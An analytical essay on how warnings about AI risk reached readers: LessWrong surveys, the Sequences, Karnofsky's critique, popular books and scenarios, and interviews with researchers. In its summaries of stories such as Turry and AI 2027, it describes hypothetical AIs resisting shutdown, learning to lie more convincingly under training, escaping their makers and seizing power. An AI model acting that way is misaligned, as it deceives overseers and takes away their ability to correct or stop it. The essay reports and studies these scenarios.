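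Few people found the site through the news or formal education. In 2011, 28% of respondents had been reading since the Overcoming Bias days, 24% had followed a link from another blog, 11% had come through a friend, and one person had come through a class. In 2023, only five people, or 1%, had found the site through a favourable news story, while 16% had come from Alexander's blog, now called Astral Codex Ten.

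### What reading changed

The Sequences were meant to improve people's reasoning and to explain the danger from AI, and the surveys contain some evidence of how well they did each.

In 2011 a commenter analysed 822 survey responses, combining how much of the Sequences each person had read, their time in the community and their "karma" (a score based on other users' votes) into one measure of involvement. More involved people expected the Singularity sooner, thought a catastrophe that would kill over 90% of humanity more likely, and more often named "unfriendly AI" as the most likely cause. The essays may have persuaded them, but people already worried about AI may also have kept reading while those who found the idea silly left. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

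The community as a whole also ranked other disasters above AI. When Alexander asked in 2012 which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity by 2100, 23% chose an engineered pandemic, 14.5% environmental collapse and 13.5% unfriendly AI, down from 16.5% the year before. Years of essays had made these readers familiar with the danger but had not convinced most of them that it was the greatest one.

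Readers' expectations about timing changed much more once AI had improved. The median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080. By 2022 the median was about 2042, earlier than three quarters of the 2016 answers, and in 2023 it was 2040. Screwtape thought recent progress in AI was the reason. Different people answered each survey, so a change in membership could explain part of the shift. The Sequences probably explain little of it, because they had been available throughout.

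Evidence on reasoning is thinner still. Alexander asked respondents a historical question and how sure they were of their answer. People who judge their own knowledge well should be right about half the time when they say they are 50% sure. In 2011, he asked about the date of Newton's *Principia*, and respondents were 34% confident on average, while 42% were right. In 2012, he asked about the birth year of the mathematician Thomas Bayes, and those who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time. Roughly 210 people with at least two years in the community and a reasonable amount of karma did no better. Alexander called the results atrocious but wondered whether he had picked a bad question. One question a year is too little evidence to draw a firm conclusion, and he compared newer members with longer-standing ones, not readers of the Sequences with non-readers.

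When Screwtape asked in 2023 which lesson people used most, the two most common answers, with 14 mentions each, were noticing one's own confusion and making sure that beliefs lead to testable predictions. A reader can adopt both habits without accepting anything about superintelligence. Some readers of the site avoid the subject altogether, and one feature request that Screwtape highlighted that year was for a button to hide every post about AI.

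### The case for length

A series of essays can supply the missing steps one at a time. One essay can explain why a machine need not share human values, for example, and later essays can build on it. Readers can skip the steps they already know.

Comments on Yudkowsky's essay about inferential distance add a further reason. One commenter pointed out that people who refuse to believe a specialist until they have seen every step are protecting themselves, because they have no other way to tell an expert from a fraud. Even a well-written summary is useless to such readers. Another commenter described a lecture on predicting what proteins do, in which the speaker skipped steps. The commenter filled the gaps with plausible guesses and seemed to follow, but after asking some specific questions realised that they had really understood only the words "homology" and "prediction".

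A Mormon commenter had encountered the opposite problem, in which people hear a conclusion without its explanation. Strangers often asked whether Mormons believe they will get their own planet after death. The commenter saw a small truth in the question and at least three large mistakes, and could not correct them without first explaining a good deal of theology. Advocates face a similar problem with people who have heard only that AI might kill everyone.

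Another argument against length, raised by one commenter, is that doubt builds up with each step in a chain of reasoning, as it does in a takeover story, so a long chain is much less reliable than a short one. This is a good reason to be wary of long informal arguments. But leaving steps out of the text doesn't remove them from the argument, and it makes the weak one harder for readers to find. The objection also applies only when the steps depend on one another. Many of the essays support the same point in different ways, or teach a habit of thought that the case about AI doesn't need.

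### Time, tone and private vocabulary

The edited version of the Sequences is roughly 600,000 words long, which takes 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The median survey respondent in 2011 spent 15 minutes a day on LessWrong. At that rate, reading the Sequences and nothing else on the site would have taken more than five months.

Writers there disagreed about how much readers could work out for themselves. One said that when he wrote for clever people who like puzzles, he left out the equivalent of every fourth sentence to avoid boring them. Another replied that this had made him less willing to read anything by that writer.

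Friendly readers also complained about tone. One commenter blamed the Sequences' limited appeal on an "idiosyncratic semi-autobiographical style", few citations and grandiose language. Another doubted that citations mattered and thought Yudkowsky had written, probably unintentionally, for people whose outlook and background resembled his own when he was younger. When Screwtape asked in 2023 what was worst about LessWrong, common answers included arrogant people, intimidating posts and the lack of a good place to start.

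Outsiders noticed the tone as well. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writing, though he counted it as part of the charm. He said one essay had helped him understand Bayes's theorem, a rule for updating beliefs on new evidence, or had at least given him the illusion of understanding it. He also admitted that an interview in 2008 had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a follower of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had already explained how their ideas differed in his post on the three schools of the Singularity, but the explanation had not reached even an interested science journalist who was about to interview him.

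A remark by Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, suggests that tone mattered to experts. According to the investor Jaan Tallinn, in a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), Looks told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks evidently listened despite the annoyance, but nobody knows how many of his colleagues were put off.

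The private vocabulary is easiest to see in a 2013 discussion about how to reach newcomers. A LessWrong user who was collecting short introductions to the dangers of AI listed twelve questions that still needed one, including why an AI would want unlimited resources and why it is hard to give an AI predictable goals. The user had seen most of them answered before, but "awkwardly, abstractly, or in the context of much longer texts". Yudkowsky had finished most of the Sequences about four years earlier.

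In the replies, people discussing how to explain these ideas to newcomers used terms that newcomers would not know, such as "FOOM" (a sudden intelligence explosion), "hungry" AIs, a "blue-minimizing robot" and "Clippy" (an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips). One participant advised leaving the intelligence explosion out of a first explanation, so that readers would have to accept only that a machine could match human intelligence and that such a machine could be dangerous. The writer could add self-improvement later. The user who had made the list wanted almost the opposite, a vivid story that would make people imagine something "fast and brutal". Neither proposed testing both versions on newcomers.

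### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, is the best-documented case of an informed outsider who read the material and remained unconvinced. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), published on 11 May 2012, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky thought the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and poorly argued, and that its approach might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that it had the right staff and organisation for the task.

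Two of Karnofsky's objections were about AI itself. One was that a powerful AI would be extremely dangerous even if its makers had tried to give it a "Friendly" goal, since any mistake in the goal could be disastrous. The other was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool works like a navigation program that calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, while an agent would also drive the car. He thought developers might avoid many of the dangers the institute described if they could build very capable tools.

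LessWrong's readers took the post's objections seriously. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, they gave it more votes than any earlier article on the site. Yudkowsky wrote a reply about tool AI, and another user, Paul Crowley, opened a separate discussion of each objection.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director and the "lukeprog" who compiled the timeline of early warnings, also replied in a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He agreed with some of Karnofsky's objections, especially those about how badly the institute had been run. He thought the others, including the one about tool AI, were mistaken, but said the institute had not answered them "in clear argumentative writing". He said the institute was working on both kinds of problem.

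The admission matters because Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known writer, had already produced hundreds of essays. A careful reader with a professional interest in the subject had still raised an obvious objection, and nobody could point him to a clear answer. Yudkowsky had covered the steps he thought readers were missing, but this reader was missing a different one. A long text leaves gaps if its author guesses wrongly about what readers will doubt, and its length makes the gaps harder to find.

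Karnofsky's exchanges with the institute's supporters show a second failure. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had agreed with much of his criticism. They defended the institute mainly by saying that its goal was so important that even a minute chance of success would make it the best charity. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight lives on average, and counting future generations makes the number far larger. But the same calculation would justify donations to almost anyone who promised to save the world. Karnofsky had rejected this argument in 2012, and pointed out that the institute's own representatives rejected it too, since they wanted support only if their arguments were strong and their organisation effective.

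Many of the supporters Karnofsky met had learned that the stakes were enormous but relied on a defence that the institute itself disowned. He was only one critic, and the supporters he happened to meet may not have been typical readers of the Sequences. He later took the danger very seriously and directed large grants towards work on it.

### Shorter ways in

The most successful introduction to the Sequences was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a retelling of J. K. Rowling's story in which Harry investigates magic by experiment. Yudkowsky published it online in chapters between 2010 and 2015. It is about as long as the edited Sequences, but in 2012, 56% of survey respondents had read every chapter published by then, while 26% had read nearly all of the Sequences.

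The novel brought more people to LessWrong than any other source in the surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024, when its share was 22%. Some of them had arrived many years earlier, so Screwtape also looked at recent arrivals. Of 42 people in the 2024 survey who had joined within the past year, eight came through the novel, nearly a decade after its last chapter appeared, and nine came through Alexander's blog.

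Screwtape, who had also found the site this way, gave two reasons for the novel's success. It was unusually popular among fan fiction readers, most of whom would never have opened a blog about reasoning, and Yudkowsky published it under the name "Less Wrong" and told readers to visit the site. Other fiction by members of the community brought in only about 1% of arrivals. Screwtape thought another Harry Potter story would probably reach few new people, and that a musical or a video game might do better.

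The novel did not change the audience's gender balance much. In 2012, 14% of the respondents it brought were women, compared with about 10% of all respondents. Those who arrived through the novel had also not necessarily read the essays. The story teaches habits of reasoning and only hints at the argument about AI, so a reader can finish it without meeting the claim that a machine might resist being switched off.

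To make the Sequences easier to use, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* in 2015. The edited collection had a fixed order, so newcomers no longer had to follow links between hundreds of blog posts, but it was still an enormous book. In 2023 Screwtape asked people who already used the site what they would pay for a printed set of the Sequences. The median answer was $25, and about a quarter would pay nothing.

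*Open Thread Winter 2024/2025*, a general discussion page on LessWrong, recommends that beginners start with a much smaller selection, the Highlights from the Sequences. Only 3% of survey respondents in 2022 and 5% in 2023 had read only the highlights. This could mean that few newcomers use them, that those who do usually go on to the full essays, or that people who stop at the highlights don't fill in surveys.

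An explanation can also begin with something similar that the listener already knows. A commenter who taught programming first described an assembly line, where an object passes from station to station, and then replaced the stations with lines of code. Students soon asked sensible questions, such as what happens at the end of the line. The comparison worked because the teacher was there to correct it. Programs, unlike most assembly lines, can loop back or branch off.

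Reading groups and question-and-answer sites try to restore this exchange. LessWrong users worked through the 2015 book together online, and volunteers led by the video maker Rob Miles built AISafety.info, where newcomers can look up their own objections without having to find the right essay. The experience of the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur, whom another commenter quoted, supports the use of reading groups. A simple test showed that two-thirds of his students had not grasped the basic ideas of his course. He spent ten minutes explaining one question without success, then told the 150 students to discuss it among themselves, and within three minutes they had worked it out. But physics questions of this kind have known answers, while a group discussing superintelligence can reach agreement without anyone being able to check whether it is right.

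No published figures seem to show how many people finished the 2015 book, how many dropped out of its reading group, or whether the answers on AISafety.info changed anyone's mind. Downloads and page views, where projects report them, show only how many people opened a text.

### The readers who left

All the survey figures leave out the people who tried the essays and gave up. Two forums might each have 200 regular readers, of whom 80 have read nearly all of the forum's founding essays. A survey would find 40% at both. But if 250 people tried the first forum and 50 left, while 2,000 tried the second and 1,800 left, the share of all newcomers who read nearly everything would be 32% at the first and 4% at the second. No survey of the 200 who stayed can reveal this difference, because it depends on how many others started.

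LessWrong has never published that number for the Sequences, but a comparison from 2012 gives some idea of how many people its surveys miss. About 1,390 accounts had written at least ten comments on the site, but only about 600 survey respondents had ever commented. So at least 800 or so fairly active users had either left or ignored the survey. People who read two essays, disliked them and never commented would not appear in either count.

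Readers can begin to sort themselves within the first few essays. A nuclear engineer who had found LessWrong through a link on another forum wrote in *Open Thread Fall 2024* (2024) that reading the Sequences had led them to conclude the site was for people who thought in similar ways. A reader who concluded the opposite would have had little reason to post.

Surveys of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good and shares many members with LessWrong, have the same weakness. A reader of its 2024 survey noted that the number of respondents had fallen by about 40% since 2022. The number of centre-left respondents fell by about 300, but their share grew because the number of other respondents fell faster, so graphs of the results seemed to show that the movement had attracted more people from the centre-left. The proportion of LessWrong users who have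 read nearly all of the Sequences may have risen for the same reason.

The team that runs the EA Forum, the movement's main website, surveyed its users in August 2023 to learn how they used the site and how it affected them. It received 609 valid responses, according to *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey* (2024). The answers helped the team plan its work, but they too came from people who were still using the forum.

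LessWrong shows a score and an estimated reading time beside each post's title, but no published analysis appears to have compared the two systematically on either forum. In LessWrong's list of posts about surveys, the highest score is 221, for a three-minute post. Two one-minute posts follow with 169 and 159, and then a 44-minute post with 150, so long posts can do well there. But scores don't show how far people read, because they count only people who cared enough to vote, and a reader can vote after the first paragraph. Finding that out would require the site's operators to publish records of where visitors stop.

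## Books and long essays written for outsiders

The Sequences mostly reached people who already enjoyed that kind of reading. Other writers tried to fit the argument into a single work that a stranger could finish. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) introduced many readers to superintelligence but presented it mainly as good news. According to Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), about 20 of the book's more than 700 pages cover the dangers. The documentary maker James Barrat focused on the dangers in *Our Final Invention* (2013), which he built around interviews with people such as Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Five later works had a larger influence on the debate.

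### Five works and their readers

Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) with his younger self in mind, and admitted in the preface that this could be a small audience. The book runs 352 pages and reads much like a textbook, defining terms and sorting possibilities into types. It still ranked 17th on The New York Times's list of bestselling science books for August 2014. Elon Musk endorsed it that month and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended the book in March 2015. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI later that year, called it the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

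Reviewers of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tended to find the prose difficult and the warning reasonable. The science editor of the Financial Times complained of "opaque language" but thought Bostrom had shown that society should start work on the problem. Tom Chivers of The Daily Telegraph called the book hard to read but rewarding, though a reviewer for an AI journal praised its clear style. The Economist's reviewer noted that much of the book was speculation, but found it plausible and worth thinking about. Bostrom had made agreement fairly easy by presenting the danger as serious rather than certain and warning that many of his points were probably wrong.

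Tim Urban wrote his two-part essay *The AI Revolution* (2015) for people who knew nothing about the subject. He posted the first part on 22 January 2015 on his blog, Wait But Why, which he illustrates with stick figures. An admirer who announced a much shorter version on Product Hunt, under the title *AI Revolution*, put the two parts at 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading. Musk recommended the essay on Twitter, and Guan (2015) called it "a perfect primer for the layperson" in *Wait But Why*, a notice for the Future of Life Institute. Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought it was probably among the most-read introductions since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with most of it but corrected many details, and warned that Urban's claim of ever faster progress was heavily disputed outside information technology.

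Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming. He wrote *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a 165-page essay available free online, to inform everyone else. Much of it concerns national security. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about threefold a year, so together they multiplied the effective resources behind the best AI by about ten each year. He extended these trends and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

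The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, praised the essay as clear and concrete and noted how little it sounded like LessWrong. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder followed the reasoning but thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated how much energy and data the trend would need. Ivanka Trump recommended the essay to her followers. Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously but also urged the United States to stay ahead of China. By 2025 he was running an investment fund, named after the essay, with more than $1.5 billion.

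*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how a fictional company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is another former OpenAI researcher. The team prepared by running about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Alexander, the blogger who ran the early LessWrong surveys, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story has two endings, and in one of them AI kills everyone. The team said its goal was accurate prediction, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

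The AI Futures Project's own account of the first few weeks after it released the scenario *AI 2027* reported almost a million visitors to the website and 166,000 viewers for one podcast interview. Video versions later reached millions more. Tenoke (2025) posted a link to the scenario on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, on the day it came out, and the discussion grew to 621 comments. One commenter had stopped reading the scenario partway through because it seemed "mostly a bunch of fantasy". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also called it a work of fiction.

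The best-known reader was probably Vice President JD Vance. In an interview in May 2025, he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had "read the paper of the guy that you had on", apparently meaning Kokotajlo. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on LessWrong, uses the interview as evidence that many people took the scenario as a warning about competition with China. The plot supports this reading, since Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models and American officials refuse to discuss arms control. But Vance may well have held this view of China before he read it.

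Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) for the widest audience of all. Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* describes it as concise, at about 60,000 words, which is a tenth of the length of the edited Sequences. Many chapters open with a parable, and the middle tells the story of an AI that escapes from its makers. The final part calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the title came partly from MIRI's belief that the public was tired of cautious, carefully tested messages and might respond to a clear and unambivalent one.

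The book entered The New York Times's combined print and electronic nonfiction list at number seven and its hardcover nonfiction list at number eight, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong post. Its endorsers included the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

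Many reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book praised the writing and rejected the conclusion, roughly the reverse of the response to Bostrom's in 2014. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book "extremely readable" and its argument "fatally flawed". In The Observer, Ian Leslie enjoyed its clarity and verve but doubted that superintelligence was close or likely to end humanity. Tom Whipple of The Times found it readable and its claims credible, and could only hope they were wrong. The difference from 2014 is probably due in large part to how much more Yudkowsky and Soares asked readers to accept. They predicted that everyone would die unless governments stopped a whole industry, while Bostrom wanted people to study a possible danger.

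Other reviewers thought the explanation itself was poor. Clara Collier, in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier work but much less coherent, with examples that don't quite make sense and premises they never fully explain. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, called it rambling and condescending, and said its authors had failed to make a scientific case. Collier's criticism is harder to attribute to inferential distance, because she knew the earlier writing. The authors had moved much of the detail to a large online supplement, so someone who read only the book would have noticed some of the gaps she described.

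### Why an AI might want something else

Newcomers ask why nobody simply tells the machine not to hurt people. Four of the five works discuss this question at length, and each gives a different reason why the instruction might fail.

| Work | Why the instruction might fail |
|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | A goal precise enough to program leaves out something people care about |
| *The AI Revolution* | The makers of a harmless product never think of including it |
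| *AI 2027* | The company includes it, but training rewards the appearance of obedience |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Engineers grow an AI and cannot choose what it ends up wanting |

Bostrom's account is the most abstract. He imagined an AI that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its makers change the goal to making people happy, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom pointed out that the AI might understand perfectly well that nobody meant this, but it would still act on the goal in its code.

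Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a particular company, date or type of machine, so a critic cannot defeat it by finding one implausible detail. But readers have to work out how it applies to a real system. His most memorable examples also assume that somebody writes the goal down, which is not how developers make modern AI. His book opens with a fable in which sparrows decide to raise an owl as a helper and put off working out how to tame it. The fable makes a very clear case for planning ahead, but it does little to explain where a dangerous goal would come from, because readers already know that owls eat small birds.

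Urban began with the reader's doubts, which he had once had himself. He had wondered why people would design dangerous robots, why they could not cut off the power, and why a robot would "want" anything. He answered with the story of Turry in Wait But Why's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. Turry, a robotic arm at a startup with 15 employees, practises writing the note "We love our customers" on small cards. Its goal is to write as many notes as possible, as quickly and accurately as possible. The system becomes far more intelligent than its makers, who connect it to the internet for an hour. Some weeks later it kills everyone, because people could switch it off or change its goal.

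The story shows how a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, the link missing from the CBS News report described earlier. Urban compared Turry's attitude to people with a person's attitude to their hair when they cut it, which conveys in one line that a machine can be dangerous without hatred. But he gave the machine a woman's name and called it "she", so a reader could easily come away imagining a cunning person. Because Turry's makers are careless, the story is also open to LeCun's objection about foolish engineers.

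Urban's drawings have a similar weakness. One shows intelligence as a staircase, with humans a step or so above chimpanzees and superintelligence far higher up. A reader sees at once that human intelligence need not be the limit. But the staircase assumes that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it brings more power. Grace and other critics dispute both assumptions. Urban also spent many pages on Kurzweil's hopes for immortality and on tiny self-copying robots that might consume all life on Earth. His main argument didn't need these digressions, which can give critics an easy target. He calculated that the robots would need about three and a half hours, or 130 doublings of 100 seconds each. After the essay appeared, Eric Drexler, who coined the term "gray goo" for this disaster, wrote to Urban that the idea belonged "with the zombies".

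In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain writes a long document of rules for its AI, including honesty and obedience to the law, and trains each version to follow it. But most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, the company can't tell honest statements from ones that only look honest, so it rewards both. A version called Agent-3 is caught lying less often, either because it has become more honest or because it has learned to lie better. Its successor, Agent-4, likes succeeding at tasks and treats the rules as an annoyance, much as a profit-seeking chief executive treats regulations.

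This explanation is the closest to how companies train AI, and the scenario also shows why they might carry on despite the warning signs. Its detail let critics say exactly where they disagreed, which led to a much more useful dispute than one about whether robots can be evil. The writer Steve Newman, for example, pointed out that the forecast needed AI to speed up research by about 250 times. If even 1% of the work could not go any faster, that part alone would still take a hundredth of the original time, so the whole could never speed up by more than 100 times. Supporters of the forecast replied that an AI better than every human researcher would leave no such slow remainder, though computing power might still hold it back.

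The scenario's dates caused more trouble. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the story in 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, but a forecaster can think that and still expect the event to come later. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, and smaller chances to many years after that. 2027 is the most likely year in this forecast, but the chance of the event happening by the end of 2028 is only 45%. Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept the earlier date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

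A single storyline also leaves out interruptions. The team's example was a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made up of the most likely events would include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The most likely story is therefore likely to be wrong about something important, usually by being too fast.

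Many readers took the date for a prophecy. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that it did not know when such AI would arrive. When its estimates moved later, the Romanian news site Antena 3 ran the story under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) referred to "that prophesied AGI moment". But concrete dates also allowed the team to check its own work. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Readers of Bostrom and Urban have no comparable way to check their accuracy.

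Yudkowsky and Soares sum up their explanation in the phrase "grown, not crafted". Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without knowing what the numbers mean. Training favours systems that pursue goals, because such systems get more done, but engineers cannot use it to specify which goals. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly compare training to evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich foods, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy. In one of the book's parables, intelligent birds think a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones, and they struggle to imagine a clever creature that doesn't care about the number.

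A parable is easy to remember and requires no technical knowledge, but its author decides how it ends, so it can illustrate a claim without providing evidence for it. Some people, including one of jemist's commenters, also reject the comparison with evolution because companies can observe and correct a system during training in ways evolution never could.

The environmental writer Jeremy Williams posted a review in November 2026 that shows which parts of the book's explanation stayed with one general reader. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, wrote that the book had explained machine learning in ways he "hadn't entirely grasped" before, and he accurately retold the idea of growing an AI. His summary then goes from the claim that nobody understands these systems to the claim that nobody can control them, leaving out why training would produce unwanted goals. He objected that a superintelligence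 might not share the urge of American capitalism to consume as much as possible. The book attributes no such urge to a superintelligence and argues, as Omohundro and Bostrom did, that resources are useful for almost any goal. A short review leaves out a great deal, and Williams may have understood this argument and found it weak, but the image of growing an AI seems to have stayed with him better than the reasoning around it.

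### What happened to the paperclips

The field's most famous illustration, an AI that makes paperclips, shows how an example can lose its point as it spreads. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were both using paperclips by 2003. In a paper that year, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make them, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. The product was deliberately silly. Few people have strong feelings about paperclips, so readers can see that great intelligence does not guarantee a worthwhile goal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the story a more practical setting, with an AI that manages a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible.

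The paperclip factory example encouraged people to think that the danger lay in careless instructions, and that the owner should have asked for a million paperclips instead of as many as possible. Bostrom had already answered this with his example of an AI told to make exactly 32. Yudkowsky later said he had meant a different scenario, in which the makers try to give the AI a quite different goal and it ends up valuing some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. Rewording the instruction would not have prevented this. LessWrong's reference page now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to avoid the confusion, though few people outside the site use the name.

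Other people thought the machine in the story was stupid. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that it makes no sense to imagine an AI clever enough to rearrange matter yet foolish enough to misunderstand a simple request. This is a good objection to a machine that misunderstands, but Bostrom's machine understands the request and pursues its own goal anyway. The misreading may be more tempting now that anyone can ask a chatbot whether the owner of a paperclip factory wants the world destroyed and get the correct answer. That answer shows that the system has this information, but not what it would do if it were acting on its own.

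Some writers took the story to be about business. In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction author Ted Chiang discussed Musk's version, in which an AI covers the world with strawberry fields, and argued that technology executives were imagining a machine that behaved like their own companies. The comparison is witty and may be fair to the companies, but it attributes the danger to the character of the people who fear it rather than to the machine's goal. Williams's remark about American capitalism suggests that some readers now come to the story with this interpretation already in mind.

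The designer Frank Lantz stayed closer to the original with *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game in which the player is the AI. Wired reported that about 450,000 people played it in its first 11 days and that most of them finished it. The player starts by selling paperclips, then buys computing power, wins people's trust by solving their problems, and eventually takes over the planet and the rest of the universe. Because each step is an obvious way to make more paperclips, players experience for themselves why an AI with a trivial goal would seek power. The game doesn't explain how the AI got this goal, since the player accepts it by starting to play.

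### What bestseller lists and endorsements prove

A place on a bestseller list shows that a book sold faster than most others in a particular period, but not how many copies it sold in total. No total seems to be public for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Supporters can also help a book reach a list by buying it at the same time. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee urged readers of a forum for effective altruists to order the book before publication. MIRI (2026) later thanked its community and said that the book might never have reached the list without this help. Some of the early buyers therefore already agreed with the authors. Their purchases may still have helped the book reach outsiders, because shops consult the lists when deciding what to stock.

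Website visits are an even weaker sign of reading. The explanation of why Agent-4 has the wrong goals comes in the chapter for September 2027, most of the way through the main story. If one in ten of the million visitors got that far, about 100,000 people read it, but the AI Futures Project did not report how many did. Several Chinese-language posts about the scenario gave its length as 76 pages instead of 71, which suggests that some of the writers copied one another.

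Endorsements show that the authors could reach important people, and they can persuade others to start reading. In *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, LessWrong users predicted that the book's title would make strangers wonder whether the authors were cranks, and that respected names would reassure them. Williams reacted much as they predicted. The title put him off so much that he left a free copy unread, but he changed his mind after people he respected said the book was worth reading.

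Experts can recommend a work without saying they accept its claims, however. Bengio recommended *AI 2027* because such scenarios help people notice important questions, and added that "nobody has a crystal ball". On Yudkowsky and Soares's website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI". Neither man said he accepted the forecast or the title, but readers who see the names on a cover can easily assume they did.

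Readers who accepted the warning did not always respond as the writers might have hoped. Altman and Musk both praised *Superintelligence* and then helped found OpenAI, which set out to build advanced AI. They presented the company as a safer way to develop the technology, so they may have understood Bostrom well. Aschenbrenner's investors put money into a fund that bets on the growth of AI.

MIRI (2025) gave a fuller account of its book's effects than most publishers would. It reported that the authors' interviews had drawn millions of views, and that several members of Congress had told its staff the book had influenced their thinking. It also found that strangers and policymakers had become more aware of the problem. But MIRI was raising money at the time and did not name the members of Congress, and AI was in the news all year for other reasons, which may also have raised awareness. MIRI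 itself said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. It also said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income it brought in, and that it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

Reviews provide more evidence about understanding, because reviewers have to explain what they read. But professional reviewers finish books that other people abandon, and very few of them record what they believed beforehand. A survey at a talk Soares gave at Harvard did ask people about their views before and after, but everyone who answered had chosen to attend.

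## Attempts to persuade AI researchers and forecasters

Most readers of these books came to the subject with little technical knowledge and gave it a few hours. AI researchers already know how AI is built, and forecasters can spend weeks on a question if they are paid to. If people reject the argument mainly because it has been poorly explained, a good explanation should persuade many in both groups. It should persuade far fewer if informed people disagree because they start from different assumptions, such as how quickly the world usually changes. A finding that the best-read researchers worry most would not show which of these is true, because worried people have more reason to read.

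AI researchers were divided to begin with. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance, often called "P(doom)", that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher estimates than the rest.

### Interviews and a test of texts

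In February and March 2022, Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. In video calls of roughly 40 to 60 minutes, Gates asked about the future of AI, laid out reasons to worry about advanced systems and discussed the researchers' replies. The invitation did not mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted only people with strong opinions on the subject. But few people answered the invitation, and Gates thought this had biased the sample towards friendly people.

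The interviews are most useful as a record of which steps of the argument researchers doubted. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the most common into survey statements. Researchers had told Gates that advanced AI was too far off to worry about, that future systems would be tools without goals of their own, and that people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. They raised these objections after hearing the standard case for concern, but they had heard it for less than an hour. Without a comparison group, the interviews also cannot show how much a better explanation would have changed their minds.

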